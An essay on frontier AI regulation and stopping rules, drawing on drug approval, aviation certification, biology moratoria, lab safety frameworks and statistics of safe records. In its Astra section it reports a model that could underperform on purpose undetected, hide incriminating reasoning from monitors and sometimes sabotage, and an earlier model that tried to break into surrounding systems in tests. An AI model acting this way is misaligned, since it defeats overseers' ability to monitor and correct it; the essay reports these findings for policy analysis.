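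**Government testers.** AI institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before release since 2024, mostly by agreement with the companies. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI used the results of such tests in its own reviews. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons that private testers lack. Governments can also act on what they learn, but so far they have used improvised means, such as the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

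Who chooses a reviewer may matter more than who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar pool, but rechecking their results would be harder than rechecking smoke readings because two honest teams can get different results from the same model.

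### Drug approval as a model for AI

When a product needs a licence, it stays off the market until the licensing authority approves it, even while the evidence is uncertain. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call rules of this kind "approval regulation". The licence depends on experiments that meet a minimum standard.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI, describes how the FDA gained this power. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days,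 required trials of effectiveness, and barred sales without the FDA's explicit approval.

The proposal for AI follows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft:

1. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computation applies for permission. It submits a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
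3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. The regulator sets the conditions of use and the safeguards that must continue after release.

*Certified Safe* argues that this would be practical because few companies can afford to train such models and they all build them in similar ways. But the regulator would have to write requirements that guarantee safety and find experiments that prove each one is met, and nobody yet knows how to do either for the most serious risks.

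Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful. A drug has a stated use and doesn't keep changing as a model does. Drug regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm to look for. A dangerous model, unlike a bad drug, can harm people who never use it, and several companies may share responsibility for one AI product. They concluded that lawmakers could first learn from other forms of regulation and better tests. Their argument is strong against copying the FDA in detail, but weaker against licensing a few of the most capable models to address named dangers, because the regulator would then know which harms to test for.

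An authority can also give in to pressure. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely than drugs approved at other times to prove unsafe later, though FDA staff disputed the data. AI companies release models every few months, so a regulator would face frequent deadlines.

### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

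*Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record of only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. That count predates a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. It also leaves out two crashes abroad of an aircraft the FAA had certified.

The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work because it has too few specialists to do it all. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA specialists never learned of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

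A congressional investigation found that some of the Boeing staff who represented the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA had full power to refuse a certificate, but it depended on Boeing for the information that would have justified refusing. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over these representatives.

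An AI licensing authority would be even more tempted to delegate testing, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. A small authority would probably delegate most of it. It could limit the damage by choosing the delegates itself, protecting them from dismissal and requiring the developer to report every change to a model after testing.

### What the law requires now

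No American law yet requires a company to obtain permission before it releases a frontier model.

| Rule | Main duties | What happens if a company fails |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
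| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
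| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, hire auditors and involve the board | No penalty |

California lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose enough for others to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) judged this a sound first step that gives policymakers evidence for later rules, and reported that New York and Illinois had adopted similar laws. It also found that California needs more capable evaluators and better information about serious incidents. New York's legislature had first voted to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor agreed to did not include the ban.

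A company's duty to follow its own framework is unclear wherever the framework is ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model of that ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The ambiguity worked in OpenAI's favour, which gives companies little reason to write their frameworks more precisely.

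The European rules are stronger. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and in many cases must use outside evaluators. A company must finish the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't have to wait for the office to respond.

The White House Accord sets deadlines but is not legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the government and the companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) reports that they are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs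 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews are also due in January.

On this timetable, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. They also choose the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The arrangement could still become useful if it becomes binding, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it so. Companies can sign contracts with auditors in four weeks, but that is hardly enough time to create a profession of people who know how to audit a frontier model.

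### How company frameworks score

If laws hold companies to their own frameworks, the content of those frameworks matters a great deal. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, a supporting quotation and a reason for each company on each criterion.

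Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. At least one company had already made each of the commitments behind that score, which counters the claim that better frameworks are impossible at present.

The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and most had no senior officer in charge of risk. Companies could copy these arrangements from banks or airlines without any advance in AI research. By contrast, no company reached 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept, and most had almost no process for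 finding dangers they hadn't already listed.

Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Their benchmark came from earlier work by a member of their team, and a critic could reasonably ask whether a young industry should resemble nuclear power. The scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first.

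Checks of what companies do are less developed. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review each year whether it followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't test whether the procedures work. Not For Private Gain published an assessment of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general in September, but could use only public information. The auditors hired under the Accord could fill this gap if the companies let them publish their findings.

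### Proposals from Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Companies would still run their own tests, qualified outsiders would check them, and scrutiny would increase with the risk. Laws would authorize governments in advance to demand safeguards, restrict access to computing power if necessary, and set graduated limits on autonomous AI research.

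Requiring companies to test their models does not by itself require the models to pass. Microsoft wants the results to inform decisions about what may proceed, which leaves open who decides and how strong the evidence must be. But compulsory testing would stop companies from choosing what governments see, as they do now, and that must happen before anyone can sensibly refuse permission.

Anthropic's position shifted during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block dangerous models and for fines tied to worldwide revenue. Large developers would have to hire a qualified independent evaluator, and governments and industry would set standards for these evaluators. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker on several of these points.

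Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to disclose an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators.

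To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. No other agency could suspend a model, and the law would override some state rules.

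Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, because a judge might have asked for better evidence before allowing the June export controls. Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The proposals differ most when the evidence is uncertain. If testers thought there was a 20 percent chance that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people, a licensing authority could refuse permission until the developer produced a better safety case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove an imminent danger that its own testers thought unlikely, and the model would stay on sale while the government made its case.

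## Pausing, slowing down and resuming

A stopping rule specifies in advance when officials must use their power to stop a model. It includes a trigger, someone who must apply the rule, and the conditions for starting again. Without a trigger, people argue about whether the evidence is bad enough while the work continues. If only the company can apply the rule, the decision falls to the people who would lose most from stopping. Without conditions for restarting, a pause may end because people lose patience, or continue after the reason for it has gone.

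### How doctors decide to stop a trial

In a large drug trial, the doctors and the sponsor usually don't see how the treated and untreated groups compare until the end. An independent data monitoring board checks the results at intervals and can recommend stopping early. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug makes no difference, one comparison at the usual 5 percent standard gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but five comparisons during the trial give at least one about 14 percent of the time.

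Boards therefore ask for stronger evidence early on. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used boundary in 1979. It counts the difference between the groups in standard errors, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance. A trial with five looks stops if the difference exceeds these values:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
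| Standard errors needed to stop | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

Only an extreme result can stop the trial at the first look, while the threshold at the last look is just above the 1.96 needed for a single ordinary comparison. The chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5 percent.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of hormone treatment, used a boundary of this type. Its researchers gave 16,608 women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the difference in breast cancer reached 3.19 standard errors, past the boundary of 2.32 for that stage. An overall index of benefits and harms also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping, and the women stopped taking the pills that July. The treatment was causing about 8 extra cases of breast cancer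 a year for every 10,000 women, too few for any one doctor to notice. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued until 2004.

A trial that stops over a correctable problem can resume. When the FDA puts a trial on hold, it must explain what is wrong. Once the company sends a complete reply, the FDA has 30 days to answer.

An AI developer has no placebo group, and much of its evidence is a matter of judgement. But it could still set a numerical threshold for stopping before it sees any results, and show the results to people who gain nothing from continuing. It could also accept weaker evidence for stopping than for continuing, as many clinical trial monitoring boards do when a treatment seems harmful.

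### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other introduced DNA from animal viruses. The pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

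About 140 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. They replaced the pause with containment measures that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. These measures included using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976.

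The moratorium had no legal force, yet historians know of no clear breach. The list of experiments was short and specific, so everyone could tell what it covered. The field was small, and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main techniques and had much to lose by waiting. Public agencies paid for most of the research, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing the next grant. The pause also lasted only seven months, and hardly anyone was yet trying to sell the results.

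Commercial pressure soon followed. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing others to copy the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence arrived. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, in the strictest containment available, and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice almost never became infected. By the early 1980s, the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Researchers had to run one of the feared experiments in a safe place to get this evidence, because waiting alone would not have produced it.

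### The gain-of-function funding pause

In 2011, two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work that ended up lasting a year. The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a possible anthrax exposure at one federal agency and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials at another. The government withheld new funding for gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily.

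The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue. Some exceptions had good reasons, since testing treatments required a MERS virus that could infect mice. The government set no end date for the pause. It commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages, took advice from a biosecurity board, and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process for individual projects.

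The pause didn't stop all the research it was meant to stop, partly because of how officials had defined it. The 1974 letter named specific experiments, but the 2014 rule depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, which people could dispute until somebody had done it. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether coronavirus research by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and its partner laboratory in Wuhan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and the NIH agreed on condition that the work would stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

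That condition was a numerical trigger, but the NIH relied on the researchers to report when it was met. In 2021, the agency told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this, saying it had reported the results in 2018. The NIH also said the viruses studied were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

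AI companies' capability thresholds have the same weakness as the 2014 definition, because they describe results that testers may not be able to establish. A rule about an action, such as starting a training run of a given size, is easier to apply but is a less accurate guide to the danger.

### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

AI companies have much more at stake commercially than the biologists of 1974 did. Suppose two of them, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the company, including its share of any damage.

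| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A continues** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 8 by both pausing.

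An unconditional promise by A to pause doesn't help, because B can still get 10 by continuing. If A instead promises to pause for exactly as long as B does, B gets 8 by pausing or 3 by continuing, so it should pause. A report summarised by Fudan University reached a similar conclusion. It proposed a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, because one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less.

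The promise works only if A can see what B is doing. If B has a chance *q* of continuing without A finding out in time, cheating is worth 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) on average. That exceeds 8 once *q* is above 5/7, so inspectors need to catch cheating about 29 percent of the time. If secretly winning the race were worth 30 instead of 10, they would have to catch it more than 81 percent of the time. Embedded evaluators could detect cheating, since a long training run is hard to hide from someone who works in the building.

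Two conditional promises can also leave each company waiting for the other to move first, unless they agree on a date or someone else sets one. If a third company kept going and captured so much of the market that A and B each got only 2 by pausing, both would prefer to continue and get 3. Regulators may also treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as collusion under competition law. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

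### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise

From 2023 onwards, Anthropic promised in its policies not to train or release a model beyond a threshold until the required safeguards were ready. The promise was always somewhat conditional, and by 2025 a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back even if its rivals did not.

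Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had come to favour competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at the highest levels. RAND had said that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

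The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. This fits the payoff table, in which pausing alone lowers the payoff from 3 to 1. But a recommendation gives B no reason to change course. For a conditional promise to work, Anthropic would have to say which rivals had to pause, what evidence it would accept, and that it would then pause too. According to TIME, the company kept a narrower promise to delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company is rarely sure that it is ahead, and under this promise it has a strong incentive to doubt that it is.

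Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, defended the change in a post on LessWrong. He argued that rigid commitments can lead a company to interpret its own requirements generously, and lead its staff to satisfy the text of a policy when other work would reduce risk more. He also doubted that one company stopping would do much good while others continued.

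Karnofsky's argument about distorted incentives is plausible, but it applies to almost any rule that costs a company money, and drug makers would say much the same about trials. The usual remedy is to have someone outside the company interpret the rule, and Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, found the new policy weak on this point. The old promise did produce results. Anthropic says it developed better filters against biological weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard, at a reasonable cost. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been expensive, so nobody can say whether the company would have kept it.

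### OpenAI's Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI slowed down its own development in the summer of 2026, and gave an unusually full account of when it stopped and restarted.

- **After the Hugging Face attack in July:** OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
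- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August:** The two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A significant number of other tasks were also waiting for more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move.
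- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run under its new requirements, while continuing to hold back some smaller experiments.
- **1 September:** OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- **3 September:** The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days.

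The evidence for the Critical designation was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws because the model might have seen some of the first test's answers in training. During the second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page.

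OpenAI published its Critical threshold long before Astra existed, and it slowed Astra when it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Earlier delays, such as those of GPT-2 and Mythos, had mainly affected release.

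However, the threshold did not cause the two-week training pause, the best-known part of the slowdown. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. Without that attack, the August warning might have led to much narrower restrictions. OpenAI also wrote the security requirements for restarting during the pause, and judged for itself whether it had met them. A company in that position can set requirements that it expects to meet soon.

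Astra's safeguards improved in ways outsiders could compare. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

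OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical designation. The company thought the improvement in Astra's behaviour outweighed the fact that it was harder to monitor, and it may have been right. Before the pause ended, a monitoring board would have wanted to know how much harder to monitor a new model could acceptably be. Astra would not have met a requirement that a new model be at least as easy to monitor as the last one.

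### Waiting periods and shared thresholds

By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted that AI development needed to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November, both companies published more specific proposals.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

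In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 people, including senior capabilities leaders, to safety and security. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

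Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend it. The wait is meant to separate everyday uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from having models build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he considers dangerous for any company to attempt.

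A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose developing the next model takes 120 days of research with the newest model's help, and research goes half as fast with the older one. During a 14-day wait, the company still does 7 days' worth of work, so the project takes 127 days. With a 90-day wait, it takes 165 days, which is 38 percent longer than with no wait. If the two models are almost equally useful, even a long wait hardly slows the company down.

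Fourteen days may still be useful for testing. METR had roughly that long, 10 business days, to examine Claude Opus 5.5, and an outside tester could finish a similar study before the new model began to influence its successor. A fixed number of days is also easy to verify. It would be harder to settle whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a given task is aimed at improving future models.

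Instead of time limits, a post signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposes agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would rise as people became more confident in AI's safety and more capable themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, explains that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra.

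Companies that agree on a shared limit need a common way to measure their models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, but comparisons require the same text, divided into pieces in the same way, and the models must not have seen that text in training. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from later training and better tools. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

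| Proposal | Trigger | Who applies it | When work may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | None, the company chose to delay | Anthropic | January, if it is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic's waiting period | It has trained a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | A company has a significantly more capable model | A qualified agency could extend the wait | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
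| OpenAI's shared limits | A model reaches an agreed limit | Not specified | When the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |

OpenAI's proposal has the best condition for continuing, because it depends on evidence rather than a date. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need. Amodei's proposal is closer to something Congress could enact, and an agency that can extend the wait could tie the extension to evidence.

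Both would work better if all leading companies had to comply, and a law could require this without companies needing to trust their rivals. Anthropic took its own measures unilaterally, nine months after arguing that one company could do little alone. They are also small enough to be affordable. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. However, the price of such a new stock can move for many reasons.

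### The case for a full halt

Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, and that all progress would stop during each wait. Even then, the policy would gain only 84 days (6 × 14). If the older model still works half as fast, the gain would be 42 days.

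By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months, or about half that if research continued with older models. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait falls far short of his own target, and the proposed law would meet it only under generous assumptions.

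Häggström wants an end to the project more than a longer wait. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), which holds that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander had argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote critical replies. Others have narrower demands. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

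Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's proposals. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to join both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example without being in the lead. He also thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work could make the risks very small. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states set stricter rules and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

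Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He had also questioned the use of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models to make extra time worthwhile. That is a reason to slow down, but it would also support a halt to training new models, since researchers could keep studying existing ones.

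His point about other countries is stronger. The payoff table included only each company's own gains and losses, and a company that paused alone lost 2. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000 for the world on the same scale, stopping alone would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. But stopping would be a mistake if it let a less careful developer take the lead and that raised the chance of disaster. Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes a disaster more or less likely, and neither has a measurement to settle it. The argument about less careful developers is much weaker against a halt that binds every leading company, including those in China. The main difficulty with such a halt is verification.

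Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". As worded, that promise has no defined trigger, and Anthropic, the company that would have to stop, is the only judge of when it applies.

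## What a record of safe stages can prove

A company that isn't obliged to stop will usually defend continuing by arguing that every stage so far has passed without a disaster, so the next one should too. A safe record does give some support to this argument, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose Juniper fails seriously in a fraction p of its sessions, and no session affects another. The chance of no serious failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. If testers see none, they conventionally rule out any value of p that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, in logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, this value is about 3/n.

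This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication of an operation. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3 percent.

If Juniper's testers see no failures in 10,000 sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million sessions a day would have 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million sessions without a failure, which is three days of the full public traffic they hoped to approve in advance.

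The true rate may be far below the upper limit, so the limit is not a forecast. Combining several limits makes the result harder to interpret because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds. A company that multiplies the upper limits for a filter and a monitor gets a more cautious figure than it may realise.

### How far use can grow

A company planning to expand wants to know how likely the next stage is to go well. To calculate this, it needs a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before anyone used the model. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean uses is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean uses is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance for n + m uses by the chance for n gives the chance that the next m uses go well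 after n have done so:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If the next stage doubles total use, m equals n and the chance is about 50 percent. If the next stage is ten times as large as everything before it, the chance is about 9 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for running time. After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it even odds of running another 1,000 without failing.

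Smaller steps don't improve the overall odds of avoiding a failure. Ten doublings take a model from 10,000 sessions to about 10 million, and the chance that all ten go well is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 percent, the same as for a single jump of that size. Small steps do reduce the number of failures that happen before anyone can react. On the uniform prior, a company should expect about one failure during a doubling, ten during a tenfold expansion and 1,000 during the single jump. This is an excellent reason to go slowly if each failure is small and the company can fix the cause, but if the first failure is a catastrophe, small steps mostly postpone it.

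### What people believed beforehand

The uniform prior poorly describes what people believe about a new model, since it implies an average failure rate of one half. Statisticians also use other priors to represent ignorance, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, the chance of a clean stage is 71 percent for a doubling and 30 percent for a tenfold expansion, compared with 50 and 9 percent under the uniform prior.

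Real information about the system matters much more than the choice between these priors. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how to use such information when expanding a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their method starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, then assumes the worst about everything else. The table shows how high that probability must be, before any use, to justify confidence in the next stage.

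| Size of the next stage | For 90% confidence that it goes well | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all past use | 52% | 93% |
| Equal to all past use | 67% | 96% |
| Ten times past use | 86% | 99% |
| A hundred times past use | 89% | 99% |

A clean record raises confidence considerably when the next stage is a modest expansion, from 67 to 90 percent for a doubling. For a hundredfold expansion it adds only one percentage point, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure, from good independent evidence, that the fault is absent can be at least 93 percent confident in a tenfold expansion, compared with 9 percent for someone who starts from the uniform prior.

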